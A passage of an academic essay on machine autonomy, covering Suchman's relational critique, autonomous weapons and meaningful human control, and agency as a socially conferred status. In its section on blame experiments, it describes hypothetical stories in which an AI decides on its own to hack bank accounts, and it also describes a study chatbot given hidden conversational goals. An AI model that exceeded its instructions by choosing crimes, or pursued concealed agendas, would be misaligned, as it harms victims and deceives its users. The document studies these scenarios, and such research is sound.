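In the publicity Suchman examined, photographs showed Cog from the waist up, so that it appeared to stand by itself. Kismet's web page had videos of the robot with Breazeal and a few other selected people, with narration that guided viewers in what to see. Suchman argues that because a recording plays the same way every time, viewers take one exchange for a lasting ability and imagine that the robot, like a living creature, has gone on developing since. In *Subject objects*, she contrasts laboratory animals, which biologists try to make as standard and interchangeable as possible, with humanoid robots, which roboticists present as individuals.

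Several people's work lay behind that individual. According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, Brooks wrote a new programming language for Cog and designed a new operating system, and Breazeal developed the stereo vision. Another researcher earned a doctorate by building the arms. Breazeal and Brian Scassellati worked on the system that directed Cog's attention. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* traces even the wish to build a sociable robot to a joint performance, something Cog did while the team was filming it with Breazeal. Kismet was never finished, and Breazeal told MIT News that she foresaw "several more doctoral dissertations" on it.

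MIT's news office printed the names of the graduate students, which counts against a simple charge of concealment. But a list of builders leaves out the work people do during an encounter with a robot. Suchman has better evidence of this work from a later MIT robot, Mertz, which stood for a week in the lobby of the building that houses the computer science department. Its makers wanted to know how accurately it recognized faces and words. Suchman studied a phone video shot by some passers-by, who exaggerated their behavior to suit the robot and did all they could to be good partners for it. When they turned to each other, puzzled and laughing, Mertz briefly became an object again.

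The robots also contributed to the liveliness. Mertz converted sound and motion into signals and produced replies, and Kismet's software used pauses in a person's speech to time its own turns. A single reading of one video isn't enough to determine how much of the liveliness came from the software and how much from obliging visitors. Garfinkel's experiment with a counselor who answered at random suggests a way to find out. Some visitors would meet the robot as designed, others would get random replies, and the test would be whether they could tell.

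### Three ways of assembling autonomy

In these cases, a machine appears to act by itself because people keep labor out of view, prepare the machine's surroundings, and present the result as though the machine were separate from that labor and those surroundings.

Suchman uses Janet Freed to represent hidden labor. Freed organized and transcribed the Macy conferences, the postwar meetings that launched cybernetics. A 1953 photograph shows her with her back to the camera, reaching toward a machine. Suchman takes the story from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who imagines a man dictating a letter, leaving to catch a plane, and finding the letter on his desk when he returns, as though dictating it had been enough to produce it. The user of a software agent is in much the same position. Suchman stresses that the people left out of such accounts are often women. Margun Aanestad's study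 of keyhole surgery, for instance, follows the nurses who arrange and rearrange the cameras, monitors and equipment, and whose work becomes more important to the operation as people notice it less.

Other researchers have studied hidden labor as an industry. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri use the term "ghost work" for jobs that companies break into small, repetitive tasks and give to people the customer never sees. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use "heteromation" for a related pattern, in which computer systems leave essential tasks to people for little or no pay while someone else collects the profit.

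Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, apply this research to supermarket self-checkouts and social media moderation. Shoppers do a cashier's work without pay, and low-paid moderators review users' posts alongside automatic filters. Katzenbach and colleagues conclude that such help is "a permanent and constitutive feature" of automated systems. Their evidence supports "constitutive" for these two systems, but two cases can't show that human help is permanent in automation generally. Elevators once had operators and now mostly do without them, though they still need mechanics and inspectors. Automation moves human work around and sometimes reduces it, and how much remains has to be examined for each system.

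Preparing the surroundings matters most in robotics. The introduction to *What is AI?*, the AI Now Institute's conversation with Suchman, observes that AI does fairly well at finding patterns in closed sets of data but that open environments are much harder, so engineering the world around a machine becomes almost as important as engineering its algorithms. Discussing Brooks's approach, Suchman likewise argues that roboticists have found it extremely hard to build a body that does not also need a specially constructed "world", one that supplies the stimuli they expected and permits only suitable responses. *Points to and shakes the robot’s hand*, an essay on social robots, reports that designers accompany these machines outside the laboratory, either in person or by remote link.

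Software agents also need a prepared environment. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee and his coauthors described a future in which a woman's software agent would arrange her mother's physical therapy, checking the insurance, the distance and everyone's calendars. The plan required clinics and insurers to publish their information in a standard form that programs could read, so the agent's independence would have depended on a great deal of labeling by other people. Language-model agents have loosened this requirement. They can read web pages written for people, so the clinics would no longer have to relabel everything.

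Framing determines where a description of the machine stops. In *Demystifications and Reenchantments of the Humanlike Machine*, a chapter of the 2007 book, Suchman borrows the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's phrase about "cutting" a network, and calls the choice of cut a "practical, political, and aesthetic question". In the photographs of Cog, the cut was at the waist. Katzenbach and colleagues mention cruder cases, such as a staged video of a Tesla driving itself and clever replies from Apple's assistant Siri that engineers had written beforehand. A cut can also be made in time, as in the count of hours for the enzyme search.

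Suchman grants that cuts are inevitable, since any description has to leave something out, so omitting people is not in itself a fault. A better test is whether the omission would change a reader's judgment. Leaving out the factory that made the phone's chips doesn't mislead a reader about Siri's wit, but leaving out the engineer who wrote the joke does.

### Dependence, constitution and accountability

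Suchman and the writers around her move easily between three claims: that machines need people (dependence), that a capacity for action exists only in an arrangement of people and machines (constitution), and that talk of machine autonomy hides who is responsible (accountability). Each claim rests on different evidence, and the objection that human beings also depend on others, yet are called autonomous, is stronger against some than others.

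The objection works well against the argument from dependence. A surgeon cannot operate without nurses, instruments and years of teaching, yet nobody concludes that the surgeon has no judgment. Needing people therefore cannot by itself show that a machine lacks autonomy. Relational critics reply that studies of hidden labor are meant to correct a lopsided record. People notice the surgeon and overlook the nurses, and they overlook even more when a company is selling a machine on the promise that it saves labor. Including the overlooked work is a good rule for describing machines, but dependence comes in degrees. If a system that used to need ten engineers now needs one, it has become less dependent, and relational critics have to be willing to say so.

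Constitution is the central claim of the relational view, and Suchman accepts that it applies to people too. The studies of anaesthesia and surgery, after all, are mainly about human capacities. But if nothing acts outside its relations, the title of the interview with Thimm is true of machines only because it is true of everything, so it cannot show that machines lack something people have. Saying anything about machines in particular requires comparing arrangements and describing how they differ. Suchman agrees, and guides this comparison with a question from the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed: "which differences matter, here?"

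A harder objection to constitution is that a capacity can depend on its surroundings and still belong to the thing that has it. Salt needs a solvent to dissolve, yet chemists treat solubility as a property of salt because other substances behave differently in the same water. Similarly, if engineers replace an agent's language model but keep its tools, instructions and task the same, and the agent now succeeds where it used to fail, it is natural to credit the new model with the difference. A defender of the relational view can answer that chemists are able to state the conditions under which salt dissolves, whereas nobody could have listed the conditions under which Kismet would charm a visitor. This answer is convincing where success is fragile, but less so as a system succeeds in more settings that its makers did not arrange. Constitution is therefore partly an empirical question about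 how well a capacity carries over to new settings.

The claim about accountability survives the objection best. Depending on other people does not by itself shift blame to them. Teachers, employers and colleagues all shape what a surgeon can do, and we still blame the surgeon for a careless incision. But a surgeon can explain the decision, pay damages and lose a license, and a machine can do none of this. Blaming only the machine therefore leaves nobody to answer for what happened.

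This argument does not depend on either of the other claims. A dog acts by itself, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites. Someone could likewise hold that autonomy is a real property of some machines and still insist that people answer for them. A company can also call its machine "autonomous" and accept full responsibility for it, so the word does not always hide anyone. Whether it does in a given case depends on who has to answer when something goes wrong.

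Suchman's account of responsibility is harder to apply. She follows Barad in holding that, because cuts have real consequences, "accountability is mandatory". For her, this means understanding the effects of an arrangement and staying engaged with them, rather than identifying an author in any simple sense. An injured person needs something more definite, such as the name of somebody to sue. If a capacity belongs to a whole network of designers, operators, suppliers and users, responsibility for it may be divided among so many people that nobody bears any, which is the result Suchman objects to in talk of autonomous machines. She could best reply that the members of a network are unequal. An executive who decides what a machine will do, and how to describe it, has far more say than the person who assembles its chips, and should answer for more. Armed forces already assign responsibility by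 rank in roughly this way, and autonomous weapons, which Suchman has written about with Jutta Weber, put that system under strain.

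## The argument applied to autonomous weapons

In April 2016, Suchman briefed diplomats in Geneva who were considering limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons that states regard as indiscriminate or excessively cruel. Much of the briefing applies her account of plans to the law of war. A legal rule, like a plan, leaves the person following it to judge how it applies to the situation, and Suchman doubted that a weapon could make that judgment.

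She took her definition from Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, who described an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Her argument covers only human targets, including occupied buildings and vehicles. It excludes defensive systems that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device.

### The legal argument

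The argument has five steps:

1. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, so anyone who uses force must tell civilians from combatants, and wounded or surrendering fighters from those who still pose a threat. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction.
2. Applying the principle takes situational awareness, the military term for understanding one's surroundings, including their politics and culture. The rules presuppose this ability and cannot spell it out, because nobody knows the conditions of a battle in advance.
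3. A machine can direct itself only where its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions for each action.
4. Nobody has managed to specify situational awareness in this way.
5. It is therefore doubtful that a weapon could select human targets by itself and stay within the law.

Suchman supports the fourth step partly with the text of the treaties. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on "common sense", and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so a programmer could not turn either into a recognition algorithm. Cameras and heat sensors can detect a person but not the person's legal status. Uniforms would help, but many fighters in contemporary wars do not wear them. Software that recognizes faces or gaits needs either a database of people someone has already listed or a profile of what a fighter looks like, and profiles produce false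 matches. Enemies also study what an army assumes about their behavior and try to subvert those assumptions.

It is less clear how much this establishes. Suchman says she argues from empirical evidence, not from principle, but she also calls the problem unsolvable and asks states to prohibit the weapons. A record of failure up to 2016 justifies serious doubt, and in some places she words her conclusion that way. But calling the problem unsolvable requires the third step to hold for every possible machine, which is a claim of principle.

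### Correct software and reliable software

Suchman also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who in the 1980s criticized the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas distinguished between correct and reliable software. A program is correct if it does what its specification says, which testers can check, partly by simulation. It is reliable in operation only if the specification also suits the conditions in which people use it. The photocopier's help system was correct, since each rule worked as Fikes had written it, but it was not reliable.

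Engineers make a system reliable by using it, or by testing it repeatedly in realistic conditions, and fixing what goes wrong. Suchman argues that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. This was plainly true of the missile shield, since the only fully realistic test would have been a nuclear attack. It is less true of a small drone in a long war. An army could let the drone's software nominate targets while a person decides whether to fire, and compare their choices over thousands of cases. But the comparison would cover only what the enemy had done so far, and it would treat the person's judgment as correct.

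### Whether the argument survives machine learning

Machine learning puts the third step in doubt, because nobody writes rules for each case when a model learns from examples. Suchman first answered this in the 2016 footnote about data formats. She restated the whole argument in "Il/legal War", a chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (edited by Bächle and Bareis, 2025). In the revised note there, she writes that the systems depend on "the availability of datasets rather than open-ended horizons of input".

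The third step no longer holds as Suchman first stated it, because a model can learn to recognize a tank without anyone listing the features of tanks. The revision moves the objection from the form of the data to its extent. Every trained system learns from limited data, but soldiers also learn from limited experience. What matters is how well a soldier or a machine copes with a case unlike the ones they learned from, and this varies from system to system.

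However, people still have to decide what the examples represent. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes targeting systems in which regularly changing one's phone number, together with other indicators, can be enough to classify a person as a combatant. This relies on an assumption about how fighters behave, and a model could apply it without technical error and still mark civilians for attack.

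Machine learning also makes Parnas's distinction more important. Testers can check a hand-written program against its specification, but a learned classifier has no complete specification, so they have to rely on its error rate on test cases. That error rate predicts its performance in battle only as far as the test cases resemble battle. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite research in which slightly different data confounded such systems. Obeying the law also requires more than recognition. Schieman argues that it involves dealing with many different kinds of rule, handling variation in meaning, and reasoning about a situation as a whole. But Schieman treats these as an ambitious research agenda, which is more defensible than Suchman's claim that no solution exists.

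### Meaningful human control

The legal argument compares a soldier with a machine, but Suchman ends the briefing with her relational view of autonomy. She and Jutta Weber, another science and technology studies scholar, had applied it to weapons in *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016). They argue that settling questions of autonomy and responsibility requires examining the weapon system together with the people involved in it. On this view, what matters is whether someone in the arrangement can still assess the target, stop the attack and answer for the result.

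Campaigners call this standard meaningful human control, where "meaningful" signifies that not just any oversight is enough. Definitions differ over when the control must be exercised. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Suchman belongs, asks for a person who is fully aware of the target area and can react to changes in it, has time to deliberate, and can quickly call off the attack. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre ask for informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a well-tested weapon with trained operators. Their definition allows a commander to exercise control before launch, whereas the committee's requires somebody to be watching during the attack.

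In her chapter for Bächle and Bareis, Suchman uses a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who selects and who attacks | Enough for meaningful control, according to Sharkey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Yes |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Possibly |
| 3 | The program selects the target and a person must approve | No |
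| 4 | The program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto | No |
| 5 | The program selects the target and attacks | No |

Sharkey excludes the third level even though nothing happens there without a person's consent, and the Israeli system Lavender shows why. Lavender nominates people as targets and a person authorizes each bombing, so it is not an autonomous weapon on Heyns's definition. But Bo quotes a report by +972, an Israeli magazine, in which one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that the target was male. Though it comes from a single source, this account supports Suchman's view that speed can make human control meaningless even where the rules require a person's approval.

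A weapon's level of autonomy can also change without any change to the machine. Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention when they work with a smaller reconnaissance drone, though a person normally supervises them. Suchman's own test looks at a weapon's design, not at what its crew does with it. This is an odd choice given her view that autonomy lies in arrangements of people and machines, but a treaty needs a test that inspectors can apply before anyone fires the weapon.

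### Heller's defense of autonomous weapons

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, shares part of the relational view. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that these weapons do not decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so when one of them kills, "a human has decided to kill". Suchman could accept most of this, but she and Heller disagree about whether a decision that people make in advance about a class of targets can replace a judgment on the spot, which is a version of the dispute about plans.

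Heller thinks an autonomous weapon can often comply with the rule of distinction, because doing so seldom requires reading minds. A soldier may lawfully attack an enemy in uniform whatever the enemy intends, so the task is to recognize a uniform. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognizing surrender means recognizing an intention, and that the signs vary with context. Heller replies that the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that they do so through a few actions, such as laying down arms and raising their hands, or waving a white flag. Similarly, he argues that civilians lose their protection if they shoot at soldiers or carry ammunition to the front line, whatever their motives.

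Heller admits that some cases need more. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person might understand the scene, while a machine would detect two armed figures and a third running toward it. But Heller doubts that a soldier would be much better than a machine at recognizing that the guns were toys.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that distinction always depends on understanding another person's mind. It is weaker against Suchman's second step. The protocol protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, and those words require a judgment about the situation even where the signs are visible. Raised hands usually mean surrender, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. Heller's account fits best at sea or in the air, where most targets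 are ships and aircraft, and worst in a city where fighters dress like civilians.

The rest of Heller's case concerns how real soldiers behave. In one experiment, trained naval officers watched incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each and judged how threatening the aircraft were. The officers gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions and paid too little attention to how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Heller adds that people who supervise a machine trust it too much or too little, or cannot stay alert until they are needed. When the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, they ignored information from their own combat system that the plane was climbing.

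For these reasons Heller wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before a battle, with time to think and no one shooting at them, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. Heller and Suchman agree that faster combat leaves people less time to judge. Suchman concludes that states should limit automation to preserve that time, while Heller concludes that people should make their decisions earlier.

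### The replies to Heller

Schwarz and Renic answer that the law of war developed around human agency, however flawed, and that setting rules for a machine differs from deciding to kill a particular person. Heller grants that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will attack. Schwarz and Renic also examine his evidence about accuracy. A figure of 94.78 percent comes from a company whose software sorts pictures of consumer goods, and a claim of nearly 95 percent for weapon detection comes from a promotional video about a product for shopping malls and hotels.

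Even if it is accurate, a figure of 95 percent would mean little unless we know what share of the people in the area are fighters. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of fighters and 95 percent of civilians. For every 1,000 people, it will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts the warning about corporate claims but argues that the machine should be judged against soldiers. If a soldier would wrongly shoot 60 civilians in that town, the machine is an improvement. He concedes that in dense urban fighting autonomous weapons may not match soldiers for decades, and perhaps never will, and he places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use them. He also argues that the law has a "machine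 logic". It sorts people and objects into either-or categories such as combatant and civilian, mostly by visible signs, and in his view soldiers can obey it only because it is this simple. He says his critics never explain why compliance always requires human judgment.

Bo's objection is harder for Heller to answer. She notes that states have not agreed on how many errors are acceptable, and that there are few statistics on how often people choose the wrong target. Heller cites experiments on decision-making and records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but the shooting records measure whether soldiers hit what they aim at, while distinction concerns the choice of target. The same gap appears in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a conversation with Horowitz in which the host observes that bombers were once lucky to land a bomb within miles of a target and that modern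 strikes kill far fewer people. This is a good argument for precise weapons, but it leaves open who or what should pick the target. Without a human benchmark, a state would struggle to meet Heller's standard, so applying it strictly would rule out many of the uses he hopes for.

Bo also rejects framing the issue as a contest between people and machines, which brings her closest to Suchman and Weber. She argues that most armed forces plan to combine the two, so it is more useful to ask how a particular team divides its work, and errors should be attributed to the team. Programmers shape what the machine proposes, and its proposals shape what officers choose. Heller accepts that teams need study but points to Ukraine, where some drones directly replace a human pilot once they have locked onto a target. But if a person chose that target, the drone is not autonomous in the sense that worried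 the diplomats in Geneva.

### Control beyond the weapon

Diplomats have found it easier to agree on the phrase than on its meaning. After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, the Geneva talks passed to a Group of Governmental Experts, which was still meeting when Suchman wrote her 2025 chapter. At least seventy states, including the United States and Britain, joined a 2022 statement on autonomous weapons that acknowledged governments disagree about what human control requires. The United States prefers the term "appropriate human judgment". An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law interprets human control broadly as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. On this reading, rules about testing and authorization can count as control even if nobody watches the attack.

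The definitions of meaningful human control refer to the people who operate a weapon and to its design and testing. None of them has an obvious place for a firm that supplies a general-purpose model to the armed forces and may disagree with them about its use. Anthropic was in that position in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The administration cut off the company, although Aaronson points out in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation* that Anthropic had been more eager than other AI companies to support national security. On Suchman and Weber's account, both the firm and whoever can overrule it are part of the configuration.

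In "Il/legal War", Suchman goes further and asks who controls the decision to fight. She worries that meaningful human control, though useful, leaves intact the belief that armies can wage war rationally with the right procedures. Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on the war. The invasion went ahead despite enormous protests, and prosecutors dropped the case against Gun in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court. Suchman suggests that human control might include refusing to deploy a weapon at all in an illegal war.

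The extension follows from her view of autonomy, since a configuration does not naturally end at the operator's screen. It also makes the concept harder to use in a treaty about weapons, because human control of a weapon is a separate matter from the legality of the war. A soldier has complete control of a rifle even in an illegal war, and a government could use a badly supervised drone in a lawful one. International lawyers keep the rules for starting a war separate from the rules for fighting it partly so that soldiers on both sides have the same duties to civilians.

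But the two sets of rules affect each other. If autonomous weapons reduce a country's own casualties, its government may find it easier to go to war. Heller adds that weapons that also spared civilians would remove another reason for restraint. He rejects nearly every other objection to these weapons but calls this one the most persuasive.

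## Agency as a status that people confer

Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons wanted somebody to answer for each killing, but they treated this as a separate matter from what the machine could do. On the attribution view, the two are connected, because an agent is whatever other people treat as an agent, above all by praising it, blaming it and expecting it to give reasons.

The sociologists Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, call agency "a socially granted license to issue actions", and hold that people acquire and monitor this license in their ordinary dealings with each other. They classify entities by the abilities others attribute to them and by their power in social networks. Contract law offers a parallel. A court will usually not hold a sixteen-year-old to a contract, even if the teenager understands it as well as an adult would.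 It usually will hold the same person to a contract signed at eighteen, even if the person understands no more than before.

### The objection to "increasing agency"

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, apply this idea of social licensing to AI research. They read publications from the mid-1990s onward to see how researchers had defined an agent. For comparison they use a scheme by the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two parts. Flexibility is the capacity to determine one's behavior and its outcomes, and accountability concerns how other people interpret that behavior and respond to it. Timaite and Castelle divide each part into three elements and look for them in six definitions from the 1990s:

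| Element | What it means | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Control (flexibility) | Determining whether a behavior occurs | 6 of 6 |
| Composition (flexibility) | Designing behavior to accomplish something | 6 of 6 |
| Anticipation (flexibility) | Foreseeing how others will react | 1 of 6 |
| Evaluation (accountability) | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | 0 of 6 |
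| Entitlement (accountability) | Having a right to act | 0 of 6 |
| Obligation (accountability) | Having a duty to act | 1 of 6 |

The exception in both rows is Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many interacting agents and thought that an agent might owe another a favor. Timaite and Castelle chose the six definitions as typical examples, so the count illustrates a habit among well-known researchers and is not a survey of the field. Their reading fits Jeffrey Bradshaw's introduction to a 1997 book on software agents. He observed that one person's intelligent agent may be another's dumb one, but that many researchers preferred to list the properties an agent must have.

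More recent researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 about "increasingly agentic" systems, and OpenAI has used the word "agenticness" for a property that may make AI more helpful. Timaite and Castelle consider such talk nonsensical. If agency is a status that depends on the observer and the setting, it cannot increase inside a model. They cite the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured" and urged researchers to study how different societies shape it. Speakers of some languages, including Samoan, can mark in their grammar who they think is acting on what, which gives anthropologists direct evidence of these judgments. According to Timaite and Castelle, people have become more willing to treat language models as agents, and this is what has increased.

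Ahearn's remark supports only part of this. Vorhölter's encyclopedia article *Agency* (2024) reports that anthropologists broadly define agency as the capacity to act, as mediated by society and culture. One can doubt that this capacity fits on a single scale without thinking that it exists only because observers attribute it. That doubt is reasonable, but Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* avoids the problem by giving each system a profile with separate levels for goal-directedness, autonomy and other abilities. Timaite and Castelle's own scheme includes flexibility, which looks very much like something a system could have more or less of.

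Timaite and Castelle's other complaint is that treating the model as the agent makes its conduct seem to be its own, and makes the company that built and sold it seem like a bystander. They warn that companies could use this to escape liability, which they call "agency washing", especially if legislators made AI agents legal persons. They would rather have regulators license agents for particular purposes and decide who is responsible for them, much as California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars. They do not describe a company that has escaped liability this way, so this part of their argument is a prediction based on incentives. They also acknowledge that an early paper on the dangers of language agents, by Kenton and colleagues (2021), placed the fault with the systems' designers.

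### How this differs from the relational view

Timaite and Castelle count Suchman and Weber as allies, and on both views agency is not something the machine itself possesses. But Suchman's configurations concern what people and machines can do together, while a license concerns how observers treat one of the parties. In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio draws on actor-network theory to take a relational approach like Suchman's, and is open to agency in nonhuman things whether or not anyone holds them answerable.

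The enzyme search shows that Claude's status as a discoverer can vary independently of what the arrangement of scientists, software and databases can do. Suppose Anthropic had published the same work under a title that credited its six human authors. The arrangement could have done exactly the same things, but fewer people would have called Claude a discoverer. Now suppose the company had secretly used a weaker model, found nothing new, and announced a discovery anyway. Claude would have had the same status, at least until somebody checked, but the arrangement would no longer have been able to find enzymes.

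### How people assign blame to an AI

If agency is a status, psychologists can study how people hand it out. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did so in five online experiments with people from Britain and the United States, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which somebody loses money because an AI or a person hacks bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The average blame ratings varied with the story:

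| Story | Blame on the AI | Blame on the person |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking and a person carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money and a person chooses hacking | 25 | 94 |
| User asks for money, a language model plans the hacking and a separate tool does it | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | 28 |

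Participants cared a great deal about who chose the crime. If the AI chose it, they did not blame the AI more for also choosing the goal, although that made it far more autonomous. They also held people to a higher standard, rating a person who decided to hack at 94 and an AI that made the same decision at 74.

The last row is the most interesting for the attribution view. When the AI was divided into a planner and a tool, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties when the story contained more of them. But the groups were recruited for separate studies, and the longer story also gave more detail about how the AI carried out the crime, so the number of parties may not fully explain the drop.

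In another experiment, which bears on agency washing, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The developer had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause of the loss, close to the AI in the version where the AI chose the crime. The AI's ratings hardly changed, and the user's fell. So when people know about a company's negligence, the machine's apparent agency does not seem to protect the company, though it may protect the customer. Participants could not blame the developer in the other stories because those stories left it out, so a company would gain more from not being mentioned than from having its product called an "agent".

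None of this directly tests the effect of the word "agent", since Carro and Lagnado never described the same conduct to one group as an agent's and to another as a program's. The stories also all concern one kind of crime, and what people say about a fictional hacker may differ from what they would decide on a jury.

The experiments do show that attributions of agency can be measured even if agency cannot. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) recounts a 2007 survey in which Gray and colleagues asked people about the minds of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and reports its finding that people judge minds along two dimensions: the capacity to plan and act, and the capacity to sense and feel.

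### Granting and denying autonomy at work

Outside experiments, people do not settle on one judgment about a machine's agency. *And say the AI responded?* (Dahlin, 2023) follows staff at a teaching hospital who treat tumors with the CyberKnife, a robot that delivers radiation beams from many positions around a patient. Its manufacturer describes the treatment as "autonomous but delivered under human supervision".

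John (a pseudonym), a medical physicist, objected to an email in which Dahlin suggested that some of the machine's tasks were autonomous. "It does not do anything on its own," he said. But when he showed her how he prepares a treatment, he described a system that considers all the beams and finds the best solution. Sometimes that solution sends radiation through an organ he wants to spare. He cannot simply correct the plan by hand, so he gives the software an altered outline of the tumor, with the awkward part cut off, and it calculates again. He described this as teaching the system. When asked who had made the plan, he had no doubt that he had.

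The radiotherapist George told Dahlin that the robot would not even know whether there was a patient in the room. His colleague Anna said that it sometimes "wanders off and acts on its own", for example by mistaking a scar for a lesion. She said she then drags the images back into line with her mouse.

Dahlin concludes that autonomy in the clinic depends on the situation. The staff mostly spoke of the robot as acting when they explained how to work with it, and denied that it acted when they discussed safety or control. This is the reverse of agency washing, because the staff kept responsibility for themselves by denying the machine's autonomy. Her evidence comes from a few people at one hospital, and some of what they said may be only a manner of speaking, as when drivers say that a car "wants" to pull to the left without considering it autonomous.

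Language models invite stronger attributions of agency because they talk back. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month chatting with Day, a companion the researchers had built with an undisclosed goal for each conversation. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." Afterwards the researchers revealed the goals. Although the chatbot had not changed, some participants felt more in control and others were disenchanted.

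### Rupture or continuity in anthropology

Anthropologists now have to decide what status to give agents in their own work. In *From Digital Turn to Agentic Turn*, an essay in the *Journal of Business Anthropology*, Artz (2026) describes having several agents analyze the same interviews, each using a different theoretical approach. One focused on how organizations work, another on how people relate technical systems to social arrangements, and a third on power. Artz compared the results, decided which disagreements mattered, and combined the results into an analysis he says he would not have produced alone. He calls this "a genuine rupture" in how anthropologists can work, though he thinks the discipline's theories, including Suchman's, remain necessary.

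*AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency* (Korkman and St. Gray, 2026), a paper from EPIC, a conference for ethnographers in industry, starts from the familiar relational idea that it is too narrow to treat agency as something a person or machine simply "has". Its report on two group discussions is mostly about old workplace problems, such as who decides what counts as a good use of a tool, who takes the blame, and whether people can argue with a system. The participants traced the last of these to organizations, not to AI. But Korkman and St. Gray also write that agentic AI goes beyond the idea of a mere tool or partner. The plainest case that AI continues something older is *Reassembling Agency*, an article in a Swedish sociology journal, which traces AI's place in scientific judgment back to the statistics of the 1700s and 1800s.

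There is less disagreement here than the word "rupture" suggests. Artz describes a change in how much work one researcher can delegate, based on his own experience with tools he builds. The EPIC discussions were about who has a say and who answers for the result. Artz has changed little on that point, because he designs his agents to need human direction and approval at every stage, and the researcher still has to defend the interpretation. On the attribution view, a rupture would come when other anthropologists accepted an agent's own defense of its findings.

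Timaite and Castelle propose a similar test for users, which is whether they would blame an agent, think it truly answerable, or exchange gifts with it. They expected these questions to sound absurd, and concluded that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". They also thought blame was pointless because models do not keep learning from experience. But Artz's agents keep a memory between sessions and improve at their tasks, so correcting them has some point. He uses them every day without owing them anything, which suggests that agents can become useful and consequential well before anyone grants them full social standing.

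### Systems that people treat alike

The main objection to the attribution view is that it cannot explain why systems with the same status behave differently. Suppose a hospital gives two radiosurgery robots the same tasks and supervision, and its staff talk about them in the same way. When a patient coughs, one robot follows the tumor and the other keeps aiming at the old spot. The way people treat the robots cannot explain this difference, because they treat both the same.

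The best reply is that a conferred status, like a driving license, isn't meant to explain performance. A person without a license may drive very well. The license determines what others will let the driver do and what they can demand afterwards, and examiners grant it partly on the basis of skill. Similarly, Timaite and Castelle can attribute the difference between the robots to flexibility, and add that the staff would soon stop treating the two alike.

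This reply preserves the attribution view but weakens the attack on "increasing agency". If flexibility is real and varies between systems, then researchers who write of increasingly agentic models can say they mean flexibility, and much of the dispute is about which word to use. Timaite and Castelle could still object that "agency" is a bad word for flexibility, because it suggests answerability, which no measurement of skill supports.

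The idea of a license also covers two different things, permission to act and recognition as the one who acted. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user in the stories where it chose to hack bank accounts without anyone's permission. A regulator can withhold permission from such a system, but people may still recognize it as the culprit, and it may still steal the money.

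Attributions can also be mistaken. Someone who believed that ELIZA understood their troubles was wrong about the program, whatever status they gave it. A defender of the attribution view can reply that the status holds until somebody revokes it, like a driver's license issued on a forged test result. But discovering the mistake requires observing what the program does, just as an examiner would have to watch the driver drive.

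## The case for autonomy as a property of the system

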